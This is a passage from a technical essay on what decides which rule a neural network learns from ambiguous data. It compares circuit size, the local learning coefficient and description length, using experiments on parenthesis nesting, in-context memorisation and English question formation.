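| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | No |

The training set had 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 symbols, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither. Each network trained on the whole set five times, for a total of a million examples. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers used 1,000 strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested. They scored the answers against Nested, so a network that follows Nested gets 100% and one that follows Equal-Count gets 0%.

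### Which rule has the smaller circuit

A Boolean circuit can apply Equal-Count by adding the symbols in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, until it has the final height. For Nested, it can do the same additions while tracking the lowest height within each block. Both circuits grow in proportion to the length of the string, but the one for Nested needs an extra comparison each time it joins two blocks. Neither circuit is proven to be the smallest possible, but they suggest that Equal-Count needs fewer gates, so the circuit hypothesis predicts that networks will learn Equal-Count.

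In a transformer, the difference is smaller. An attention head that attends equally to all earlier symbols can compute their average, which has the same sign as the height. The network uses the same weights at every position, so the weights that compute the height at the end of the string also compute it everywhere else. Nested then takes one more layer, which checks whether the height was negative anywhere. A one-layer network has no later layer to do this check.

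### The rule changed with depth

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, they trained 15 networks with different starting weights and data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds it had trained on.

| Layers (90 networks each) | Typical rule | Exactly 0% on the OOD test | At least 90% on the OOD test | Rule that weight decay favoured |
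|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal-Count, or a third rule | 61 | 0 | Equal-Count |
| 2 | Close to Nested | 0 | 15 | Nested |
| 3 | Very mixed | 5 | 13 | Equal-Count |

The one-layer results are what we would expect if Nested needs a second layer. The two-layer results are hard to explain by gate count. Those networks could have learned Equal-Count, but only 2% of them scored below 20% on the OOD test. With the strongest weight decay, all the two-layer networks learned Nested. However, most networks that leaned towards Nested followed it imperfectly, and only three of the 270 rejected every OOD string.

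Li and colleagues conclude that weight decay favours systematic rules, and that the simplest rule depends on the network's settings. This fits the reversal between two and three layers if weight decay selects the simplest rule. But they did not measure the parameter norm that each rule needs, and the smallest norm may not explain the reversal. A three-layer transformer can do anything a two-layer one can, by having its third layer add nothing to the residual stream, so the smallest norm for either rule can't increase when the network gains a layer. For the ranking to flip, a third layer would have to reduce the norm more for Equal-Count than for Nested, even though Equal-Count needs only one layer. It seems at least as likely that the third layer changes which solution training finds.

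Networks with identical settings also learned different rules. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, often moved the OOD score by ten percentage points or more. The largest change was over 90 points. The circuit complexity of the two rules is the same in every run, so it can't explain these differences.

The type of network also mattered. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. All of them scored above 60% on the OOD test, so none learned Equal-Count. An LSTM already has to carry information about the string from symbol to symbol, and storing whether the height has ever been negative takes only one more bit. This may make Nested relatively simple for an LSTM to implement.

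### A third rule, First-Symbol

Li and colleagues found a third group of networks that accepted an OOD string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. These networks scored about 55%, because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing parenthesis. All 18 networks in the group had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with those settings.

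The First-Symbol rule alone would fail in training. It accepts every correctly nested string, but it also accepts the half of the negative examples that start with an opening parenthesis. The 18 networks labelled those examples correctly, so they must also have been doing something else. Li and colleagues suggest that First-Symbol comes from a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training, and that the network later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar stage.

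A simple rule also describes what these networks do on every string. They accept a string if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This rule is Equal-Count plus the first check that Nested makes. It fits the training data perfectly and needs only one more AND gate than Equal-Count. All one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned plain Equal-Count, so weight decay removed an unnecessary part of the rule in these networks, as we would expect from a preference for small circuits.

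### Attention patterns predict the rule without implementing it

Li and colleagues asked whether they could predict a network's OOD behaviour from its internals on strings like those in training. They examined where each attention head attended from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. Some heads separated the positions with negative height from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

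These heads were a good sign of Nested. Among the two- and three-layer networks that had one, 96% rejected more than half of the OOD strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected that many had no such head.

Depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted the rule better than the attention heads did, as long as the predictor had seen other networks with the same depth and weight decay. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, those three settings alone scored 0.54, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance, while the attention heads scored 0.73. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Li and colleagues found a similar signal in language models that turn English statements into questions.

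The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which erases the pattern but leaves the rest of the network intact. The result depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads attend to positions where the height is negative. Networks with these heads became worse at rejecting the OOD strings.
- Sign-matching heads attend to negative positions if the string ends below zero, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Networks with these heads became better at rejecting the OOD strings.

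The second type of head predicts Nested but works against it. Li and colleagues suspect that these heads are either a side effect of learning Nested or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it substantially changed the out-of-distribution answers. A researcher who measures a learned circuit's size by pruning every component that makes no difference on training-type strings may therefore remove parts that determine what the network does on other strings.

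### Measuring how tightly a solution fixes the weights

Counting gates predicted the wrong rule for two-layer networks. The LLC instead starts from the weights of a trained network. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by volume. Take a setting of the weights where the loss is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε

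V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which I leave out here.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). Its length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

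| Tolerance ε | Length of interval for w² | Length of interval for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The second loss has a flatter bottom, so tightening the tolerance excludes a smaller share of the settings. The LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve a small error. This is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

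When several weights each affect the loss separately, their exponents add up. If a model has d weights and each contributes a term like w² to the loss, then λ = d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Neural networks have many weights that matter little or can compensate for one another, so their LLC is usually well below d/2.

### Why a lower LLC should win when the losses are equal

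Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings, called the prior, and updates it using the training data. After n examples, the probability of each setting under the updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss. Researchers approximate this ideal when they draw weights at random and keep those that fit the data.

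The factor e^(−nL) heavily penalises any setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum. Around each solution, the surviving settings therefore have a volume of roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying by the penalty for the minimum loss itself gives the probability of that region. The negative logarithm of this probability, up to a constant shared by all regions, is the free energy:

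F ≈ nL + λ log n

A solution with a lower free energy is more probable. For two solutions A and B, the log odds in favour of A are

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If the losses are equal, the first term disappears, and the odds favouring the solution with the lower LLC are n raised to the power of the difference in LLC. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.25 makes that solution ten times as probable as the other. Its advantage grows with more data.

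### Estimating the LLC by sampling

In a real network, nobody can calculate V(ε) directly. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander around a trained solution and recording how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the solution)

SGD updates the weights with random noise added at each step, and a slight pull towards the starting solution keeps them from drifting to a different one. The number β controls how far the weights move, and its theoretically recommended value is 1/log n.

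The formula gives the right answers for the two simple losses. Without the pull, the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to e^(−nβL). For L = w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For L = w⁴, the basin is flatter, so the weights wander further but the loss rises less, averaging 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The true LLCs of these networks are known from theory, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. The true LLC of an image classifier is unknown, so they only compared estimates with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to solutions with lower estimated LLCs and better test accuracy.

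The estimate depends on how large a neighbourhood the sampler explores. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that anyone who uses a local coefficient has to choose this scale. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet set nβ to 100 for their work on parentheses and used a fairly strong pull towards the starting point. With those settings, the estimate for the loss w² would be about 0.14 instead of 0.5, because the pull restrains the weight more than the loss does. Such estimates can still show which of two similar networks has the higher LLC, but putting their values straight into the formula for the odds would be risky.

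### Changing the data to change the rule

If networks learn the solution with the lower LLC, raising a solution's LLC should steer training away from it. Wang and Murfet tested this on Li's task by changing the training strings, without including any on which the two rules disagree.

First, they had to find out which strings affect the LLC of each rule. They took 30 of Li's two- and three-layer networks and 1,024 training strings. For each network, they let the weights wander as in the LLC estimate and recorded how the loss on each string varied together with the loss on the whole training distribution. From this they estimated how much the network's LLC would change if that string appeared more often. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of string stood out:

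- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. More of these should raise the LLC of Nested.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and the height tends to be negative for much of the string, as in `))(())`. More of these should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all of these strings. Wang and Murfet made the first new dataset by replacing 36,600 of the 100,000 negative examples with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 negative examples and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They then trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets.

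| Training data | Intended effect | Change in LLC | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Raise the LLC of Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | Fell for both, and more for Nested | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned. All 100 networks learned Equal-Count, whereas the original data had produced a mixture.

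The second intervention was meant to move the networks towards Nested by raising the LLC of Equal-Count. It did move them that way, but by lowering the LLCs of all the networks that Wang and Murfet checked, most of all those close to Nested. They suggest that their method, which estimates the effect of very small changes in the data, may be unreliable for changes this large.

The structure of the strings may explain part of this result more simply. In an almost nested string, the height is negative only at the last two positions, so a network that looks for negative heights has little evidence for rejecting it. In an almost equal string, the height is often negative at many positions, so Nested can reject it easily. Neither kind is unusual for a network that counts, because both end two steps away from zero, as do about four in ten random strings of 20 symbols with unequal counts. This explanation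 does not account for the fall in the LLC of Equal-Count as well.

The experiment is good evidence that changes in LLC can help predict which rule networks will learn, especially since the training strings didn't distinguish between the rules. It is weaker evidence that the LLC causes the outcome. Strings that are hard for a Nested solution probably also cause larger errors in a partly formed Nested circuit early in training, and gradient descent might move away from the circuit for that reason alone. An intervention that changed the LLCs without making either rule harder to learn would distinguish between the two explanations.

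### The odds are not as lopsided as the formula suggests

The formula also predicts the size of the preference. Suppose, for illustration, that Nested's LLC were 0.5 higher than Equal-Count's, which is a small gap for networks with over 100,000 weights. With a million examples, the odds in favour of Equal-Count would be 1,000,000^0.5, or 1,000 to 1. Li's million examples were 200,000 strings repeated five times, and if only distinct strings count, the odds would still be about 450 to 1. In either case, we would expect at most an occasional Nested network among 100.

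The original data gave a mean OOD accuracy of 0.310. If every network followed one of the two rules exactly, there would be 69 Equal-Count networks for every 31 Nested ones, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. To produce those odds with a million examples, the LLCs would have to differ by only about 0.06. Two algorithms could have LLCs that close by coincidence. But in Li's experiment, six of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay produced both Nested networks and networks of other kinds, and the same coincidence is unlikely to occur in all six.

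Part of the problem may be how the formula is applied. It assumes equal losses, and with a million examples even a tiny difference matters. The 1,000-to-1 advantage disappears if the Equal-Count solution gives one extra training example a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1. Li's networks were all at least 99% accurate, but that standard is far too loose to guarantee losses that close.

The formula also leaves out the constant c in the volume. If c is 1,000 times larger for Nested, this cancels the advantage of Equal-Count. For a fixed pair of solutions, constants like this matter less as the dataset grows, but they may still matter at a million examples.

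Weight decay complicates the comparison further. If training adds a weight penalty to the average loss, the penalty belongs in the first term of the formula, where n multiplies it, so a modest difference in parameter norm could outweigh a difference in LLC. The result would then depend on circuit efficiency, as in the account of grokking by Varma and colleagues.

The other possibility is that gradient descent doesn't approximate sampling from the Bayesian posterior closely enough for the formula to apply. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, concluded that the posterior is the main influence on which function SGD finds, and that settings such as the learning rate and batch size have a smaller effect. Wang and Murfet cite this work in support of their approach, but say the correspondence between SGD and Bayesian sampling remains a hypothesis.

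Several results on these pages suggest a looser relationship. The posterior has no learning rate, yet Lau and colleagues found that the learning rate affects the LLC of the solution. Training time also matters. In Li's experiment, networks that settled on Nested often did so long after fitting the training data, and only 53% of the transformers had settled on either rule by the end of training. Some of the mixture may therefore come from networks that were still changing when training stopped.

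The LLC comparison seems useful for predicting which way a change in the data will move a group of networks. Predicting what a single network will do would require training to match sampling much more closely than anyone has shown for this task.

### Does the LLC measure circuit size?

The two measures agree in a simple case. Suppose a learned circuit uses k weights, each of which must have a specific value, and the rest of the network has no effect on the loss. If the loss rises quadratically in each of the k directions, the LLC is k/2. A smaller circuit leaves more weights free and has a lower LLC.

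A low LLC does not guarantee a small learned circuit, because some of the circuit's connections may be redundant. Suppose the output depends on the sum of two weights, and the sum has to be 1. A change in one weight can be offset by the other, so there is only one constraint on the two connections, and the LLC is 1/2, the same as with a single connection. Ignoring redundancy in this way may be an advantage over counting active neurons, since that count includes redundant ones.

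The LLC can even rank two solutions in the opposite order from circuit size. Imagine a neuron that multiplies its input by a weight u and sends the result to two outputs, through weights v₁ and v₂. Both outputs should always be zero. The network can achieve this in two ways:

| Solution | Nonzero weights | Loss near the solution | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0, v₁ = v₂ = 1 | 2 | About 2u² | 1/2 |
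| u = 1, v₁ = v₂ = 0 | 1 | About v₁² + v₂² | 1 |

Both solutions compute the same function, whose smallest circuit has no gates. The first has more nonzero weights but a lower LLC, because only one weight has to be exactly right. So two settings of the weights can have different LLCs even when their circuit complexity, which depends only on the function, is the same.

The LLC also depends on the training data, unlike the size of the smallest circuit for Nested. Wang and Murfet measured the same trained networks on three datasets and got different LLCs.

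The three-bit example shows where this dependence comes from. Suppose a linear model predicts the answer as w₁a + w₂b + w₃c and is trained on the four examples in which b and c are equal. "Copy a" is the solution with weights 1, 0 and 0, but the data only require that w₁ be 1 and that w₂ and w₃ sum to zero. These two constraints give an LLC of 1. Adding the example 001 → 0 also forces w₃ to be zero, which raises the LLC to 3/2 even though the model still computes "copy a".

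Before that example is added, weights of 1, 1 and −1 fit the data as well as weights of 1, 0 and 0. But on the input 010, the first set gives 1 and the second gives 0. Both sets lie on the same line of perfect solutions and have the same LLC, so the LLC can't help choose between them. Circuit size can still distinguish them, because copying *a* takes one connection and the alternative takes three.

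Wang and Murfet did not measure the size of the circuits their networks learned, so their experiment can't show whether circuit size changed with the LLC. A direct test would have to estimate both in the same networks, at several depths. If the circuit hypothesis is right once it accounts for architecture, two-layer networks should learn a smaller circuit for Nested than for Equal-Count, and three-layer networks should learn a larger one.

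## Description length weighed against fit to the data

The formula that compares solutions by their LLCs adds a penalty for complexity to the loss. Description length strikes a similar balance by counting bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a dataset, and the sender wants to transmit the answers. The sender can transmit a rule first, and then the corrections that the receiver needs wherever the rule is wrong or unsure. The two-part description length is the sum:

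total bits = bits to state the rule + bits to correct its errors on the data

The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that minimises the length of the rule's own description plus the length of the data when encoded using that rule. Some researchers use this principle to predict what networks learn, as if training were a search for that rule.

### The best rule depends on the amount of data

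If a rule gives the right answer a probability of p, correcting its prediction takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0 bits when p is 1, and 1 bit when the rule splits the probability evenly between two answers. If a rule for yes-or-no questions is wrong on 1.3% of examples and gives each of its answers a probability of 98.7%, the corrections take about 0.1 bits per example on average.

A 100-bit rule that needs an average of 0.1 bits per example to correct its errors takes 100 + 0.1N bits to transmit the answers for N examples. A 1,000-bit rule that is always right takes 1,000 bits for any N. The two totals are equal when N is 9,000. The sender could also transmit no rule and list the answers, at 1 bit each.

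| Examples | List of answers | 100-bit rule | 1,000-bit exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 105 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 |

The list gives the shortest total description up to 111 examples, the short rule does from there to 9,000, and the exact rule does after that. The preferred solution changes even though both rules stay the same length.

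When two rules both fit the data perfectly, as copying and parity do on the four three-bit examples, neither needs any bits for corrections, so the shorter rule gives the shorter total description at any dataset size. If the rules differ even slightly in fit, that difference can outweigh the difference in their lengths when there are many examples, as with the LLC.

### Measuring a rule by how quickly a network learns it

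Nobody can read off from a trained network how many bits its rule takes to state. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate the number with prequential coding, a method in which the sender never transmits the rule. The sender and receiver agree in advance on an untrained network and a training method. For each new answer, both of them train the network on the answers already sent and use its prediction to encode the next one. Early answers are expensive, because the network has learned little. By the end, the receiver can train the same final network as the sender, so the extra bits along the way must have paid for the rule:

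bits to state the rule ≈ sum over all examples of (cost with the network so far − cost with the final network)

A rule counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. Suppose encoding each answer takes 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 100 and 0.1 bits after that. The rule's estimated length is the total excess over 0.1 bits per answer, which is 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 130 bits. Retraining after every answer would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained only at selected dataset sizes, spaced further apart as the dataset grew.

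They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, in which the network had to decide whether the digit was 5 or higher. The images contained up to three features that a network could use:

- **Shape** is the digit itself.
- **Colour** is red or green. In some images red goes with high digits, and in the others with low digits.
- **The watermark** is a pattern of 32 pixels along one edge. It shows which meaning the colour has, but a network can use it only by memorising the patterns.

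In the first experiment, shape always gave the right answer and colour gave it in 75% of the images, with no watermark. Encoding the labels using colour alone takes about 0.81 bits per image, so a network should switch to shape once the dataset is large enough for the bits saved to exceed the extra length of the shape rule. In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy and left about 0.61 bits per image to encode. Colour alone was useless because each of its two meanings applied to half of the images. Colour and watermark together gave the right answer every time, but the network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them.

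To estimate the description length for each feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data with all the other features shuffled. From the totals, they predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from one feature to the next. Separately, they trained small fully connected networks on the original data at many dataset sizes and recorded the size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

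The networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment, and from shape to the watermark in the second. Making the initial feature less reliable made each switch happen earlier, while adding watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use a bit of both features, whereas each candidate rule used only one.

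More data therefore made the networks more reliable on new kinds of image in the first experiment but less reliable in the second, because a network that depends on memorised watermarks fails when the watermarks change. A preference for simple rules can lead to either outcome.

The prediction's success is less surprising because the researchers measured a feature's complexity by how fast the same kind of network learns it alone. They then used these speeds to predict which feature a network would learn from a mixture. The prediction could still have failed, because features might have interfered with each other in the mixture. But a rule with a tiny circuit would count as complex by this measure if networks learned it slowly, so the result does not show that some independent property of the rule, such as its number of gates, decides what the network learns.

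### Memorising tasks instead of answers

In-context learning is a language model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks learn to handle tasks outside that set.

In one of their settings, each task is an urn that contains balls of several types. The transformer sees a sequence of balls drawn from one urn, putting each ball back, and has to predict the next. Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the rest of the balls are blue. After the sequence red, red, blue, two strategies give different predictions:

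- The memorising predictor considers only the two training urns. The first produces this sequence with probability 0.081 and the second with probability 0.032. The predictor weights them accordingly and gives red a probability of 0.70.
- The generalising predictor allows for any mixture of balls. It counts each colour, adds one to each count and gives red a probability of 3/5, or 0.60.

The memorising predictor does better on the training urns because it has stored their contents. On a new urn that is half red, it will eventually settle on the 20% urn, which fits such sequences better than the 90% urn, and it will stay wrong however many balls are drawn. The generalising predictor's estimate will approach 50%.

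Wurgaft and colleagues also used a regression setting, where each task is a different linear formula, and a classification setting, where the transformer labels an item. They trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks (or, for classification, labelled items). With few tasks, the transformers came to behave like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks like the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalised first and memorised later.

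Here the memorising predictor has a lower training loss but needs more bits, so its advantage appears only after a lot of training. This order is the reverse of the one in grokking.

### A formula for loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues measured complexity by writing each predictor as a Python program. They removed comments and unnecessary spaces, added any table of numbers the program needs, and ran the result through four standard compressors. Their estimate of complexity, K, was the smallest compressed file size in bits. Unlike the generalising program, the memorising program needs a table of all the training tasks, so its K rises with the number of tasks.

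Their formula gives the log odds that the transformer has adopted the memorising predictor (M) over the generalising one (G):

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks. If α is 0 and both β and γ are 1, the expression is the difference between the two-part description lengths, in units based on natural logarithms. The three constants adapt the expression to real networks. A positive α means that a network learns less from each further example than an ideal learner would, a β below 1 reduces the penalty for long programs, and γ scales the loss term. The transformer's predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

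The researchers fitted the constants to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks and kept the other 20% for testing. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs in the regression setting and agreed with 92% of their labels in classification. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without α, the formula predicted that transformers would memorise much too early, and without β it penalised complexity too heavily.

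The formula also predicts that a transformer will switch from generalising to memorising when the log odds reach zero. If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training time before the switch. The measured times did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the two longest runs departed from the prediction.

These are impressive results for a formula with three constants and no access to the weights. However, transformers with wider MLP layers memorised more, and the formula could match this only with a smaller value of β, one of the constants. The compressed size of the Python programs is the same for every transformer, so it cannot predict the effect of width.

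Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain a similar pattern without description length. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one, and found two thresholds in the number of sources generating the sequences. Below the first, the network memorises the sources before the circuit for the best generalising strategy can form. They attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. Above the second, it keeps generalising indefinitely, and their evidence suggests that it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many sources.

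Under Wurgaft's formula, a predictor with a lower loss eventually replaces one with a higher loss, although this may take extremely long. Gibson and colleagues instead find that the period of generalising lengthens steeply near the second threshold, fitting a curve that becomes infinite there. The two accounts are difficult to tell apart in practice because a finite training run can hardly distinguish an infinite wait from a very long one.

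### Where code size gave the wrong answer

In the classification setting, the transformer receives a series of labelled items and must label a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor stores the labels of all the training items and ignores the examples in the input. The generalising predictor finds the most similar items in the input and copies their labels.

When each item was a list of 16 numbers and there were few training items, both predictors performed about equally well. The loss term was therefore close to zero, and the formula's prediction depended mainly on complexity. The two programs had roughly the same compressed size, so neither had a clear advantage. The transformers nevertheless behaved very much like the memorising predictor.

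Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that memorising a few items must be much simpler for a transformer than searching the input and copying a label. To get a good fit, they multiplied the generalising program's size by five in the three conditions with 16 numbers. Even then, the formula underestimated how much the transformer memorised in some cases with few items. They acknowledge that code size doesn't reflect which operations are simple for a transformer.

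In most of the experiments, complexity varied because the table of tasks grew. A circuit that compares the input with every stored task grows in much the same way, so a good fit in those experiments does not favour program length over gate count. The two measures are more likely to diverge when the table is small and the comparison depends on the algorithms. Compressed code size needed a correction by hand in that case, which makes this failure informative.

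### Word order or sentence structure

Forming questions in English is closer to copying and parity because a network could learn either of two generalising rules. English speakers turn "The dog will chase the cat that can climb" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb, a rule about word order, or the auxiliary of the main clause, a rule about hierarchical structure. The rules disagree on "The dog that can bark will sleep". The word-order rule gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?"

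Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on five artificial datasets whose training examples fit both kinds of rule:

- forming questions in English
- forming questions in German
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past tense to present tense
- choosing a singular or plural verb ("simple agreement")

The first four had 100,000 training examples each, and the last had 50,000. Ahuja and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences where only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer.

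One study compared five training objectives. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word from the words before it, including those in the original sentence. The other objectives train it to predict only part of the text, such as the question, the words missing from a few gaps, or a single label for the right verb. Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on sentences like those in training, but only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule on all the datasets. Its average score was about 76% on English questions and tense changes, and some of the five runs with different random seeds reached 100%.

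The exceptions came mostly from the objective closest to language modelling, which differs only in leaving the original sentence out of the loss. It averaged 60% on English questions with a 12-layer network, and it matched language modelling on German questions and passives for some network sizes.

The training objective matters to the circuit hypothesis because it changes what the network has to compute. Moving the first auxiliary is simpler than finding the main clause. But a network that must predict entire sentences has to model how they are put together, and hierarchical structure may be a shorter way to do that. The smallest circuit for predicting the whole text therefore does not necessarily contain the smallest circuit for choosing the verb.

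### Comparing grammars by their total cost

Ahuja and colleagues tested the idea about shorter accounts by writing grammars for the agreement task. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", while the word-order rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". They used a context-free grammar, which builds phrases inside other phrases, for the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar, which produces a sentence from left to right, for the word-order rule. For comparison, they added two simpler grammars, one that lists every sentence type in the training data and one that lets any type of word follow any other.

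The researchers ranked the grammars by posterior probability, as in the Bayesian argument for the LLC. They did this for a diverse dataset with 120 sentence types and a simple one with 12. The prior is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules. Taking negative logarithms turns the product of the prior and the probability of the data into a two-part description length, which is the length of the grammar plus the length of the data when encoded with that grammar. The lengths below use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.

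| Grammar | Diverse data: grammar + data | Simple data: grammar + data |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical rule) | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Regular (nearest noun) | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List of sentence types | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| Any word type after any other | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

For the diverse data, the hierarchical grammar gives the best trade-off between description length and fit, and transformers trained on those sentences followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. For the simple data, the grammar with the best trade-off follows neither rule, and the transformers produced the right verb about half the time, favouring neither rule. The ranking of the grammars stayed the same under all 49 versions of the prior that the researchers tried.

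Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, which rests on two datasets and depends on how they counted the data. For the data's description length in the table, they counted each sentence type once, because they wanted to compare sentence structures regardless of how often each one appears. But the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, so they saw each of the 120 types about 400 times. Counting every sentence would make the data's description length about 400 times as large, and the list of memorised types would then give the shortest total description. An ideal learner that counted this way would memorise the types, but the transformers did not.

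The size of the gap also depends on how the grammars are written. When the researchers used an automatic search to improve the two main grammars, the regular grammar's total on the diverse data fell from 1,235 to 1,051, while the hierarchical grammar's fell from 1,006 to 984. The hierarchical grammar still had the lower total, but by 67 units instead of 229.

### Both rules in one network

A network that follows the hierarchical rule may still contain the other one. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both in a language model partway through training on English questions, when it gave the hierarchical answer only 30% of the time. They gave each attention head a switch and trained the switches while leaving all the weights unchanged. The result depended on the examples they used:

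| Examples used to set the switches | Accuracy on ordinary sentences | Hierarchical answers on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training sentences | Unchanged | 23% |
| A few of the test sentences | Not the target | 100% |
| Training sentences, with a penalty for hierarchical answers on a few test sentences | 100% | 0% |

The second row shows a subnetwork for the hierarchical rule, and the third shows one for the word-order rule. Both persisted through the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. The word-order subnetwork disappeared only when the researchers added training sentences that contradicted it.

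Using the test sentences to choose switches might assemble a rule from parts that the network does not normally use together. To check for this, the researchers ran the same search on networks with random weights, where it never did better than chance. This rules out a search powerful enough to find any rule in any network, but the search could still be recombining useful parts of a trained network. Networks with only one attention head per layer are also puzzling, because they gave hierarchical answers about 70% of the time, yet the search generally found neither subnetwork in them.

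If both subnetworks are real, training on ambiguous data changes how much each contributes to the output, rather than picking one rule and discarding the other. Weight decay does the same to memorising and generalising circuits in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking. Counting the heads and connections each subnetwork needs would then test the circuit hypothesis more directly than comparing grammars.

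### Short programs that need large circuits

The length of compressed code or a grammar depends on how researchers wrote it, and the same rule can be written at different lengths. Circuit complexity and Kolmogorov complexity avoid this problem because they are defined by the smallest possible circuit and the shortest possible program. But rules can rank differently under these two measures.

The difference comes from loops. A program for parity, for example, stays the same length as the input grows, while the circuit grows with every added input bit. Doubling the number of times a program repeats an operation adds at most about one bit to the program, but it doubles the size of a circuit that copies the program step by step. Sometimes, but not always, a much smaller circuit exists. For example, adding 1 a million times is the same as adding a million once.

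Shannon's proof that most functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates leads to an extreme case of a short program computing a function that needs a large circuit. The program goes through all the functions of n bits in a fixed order, tries every circuit below that size on each one, and stops at the first function that no such circuit computes. It can then look up the function's output for any input. The program's length is the same for every n, apart from the space needed to write n itself. With 30 input bits, the function needs a circuit with tens of millions of gates, while the program might fit on a page but would take far too long to run in practice.

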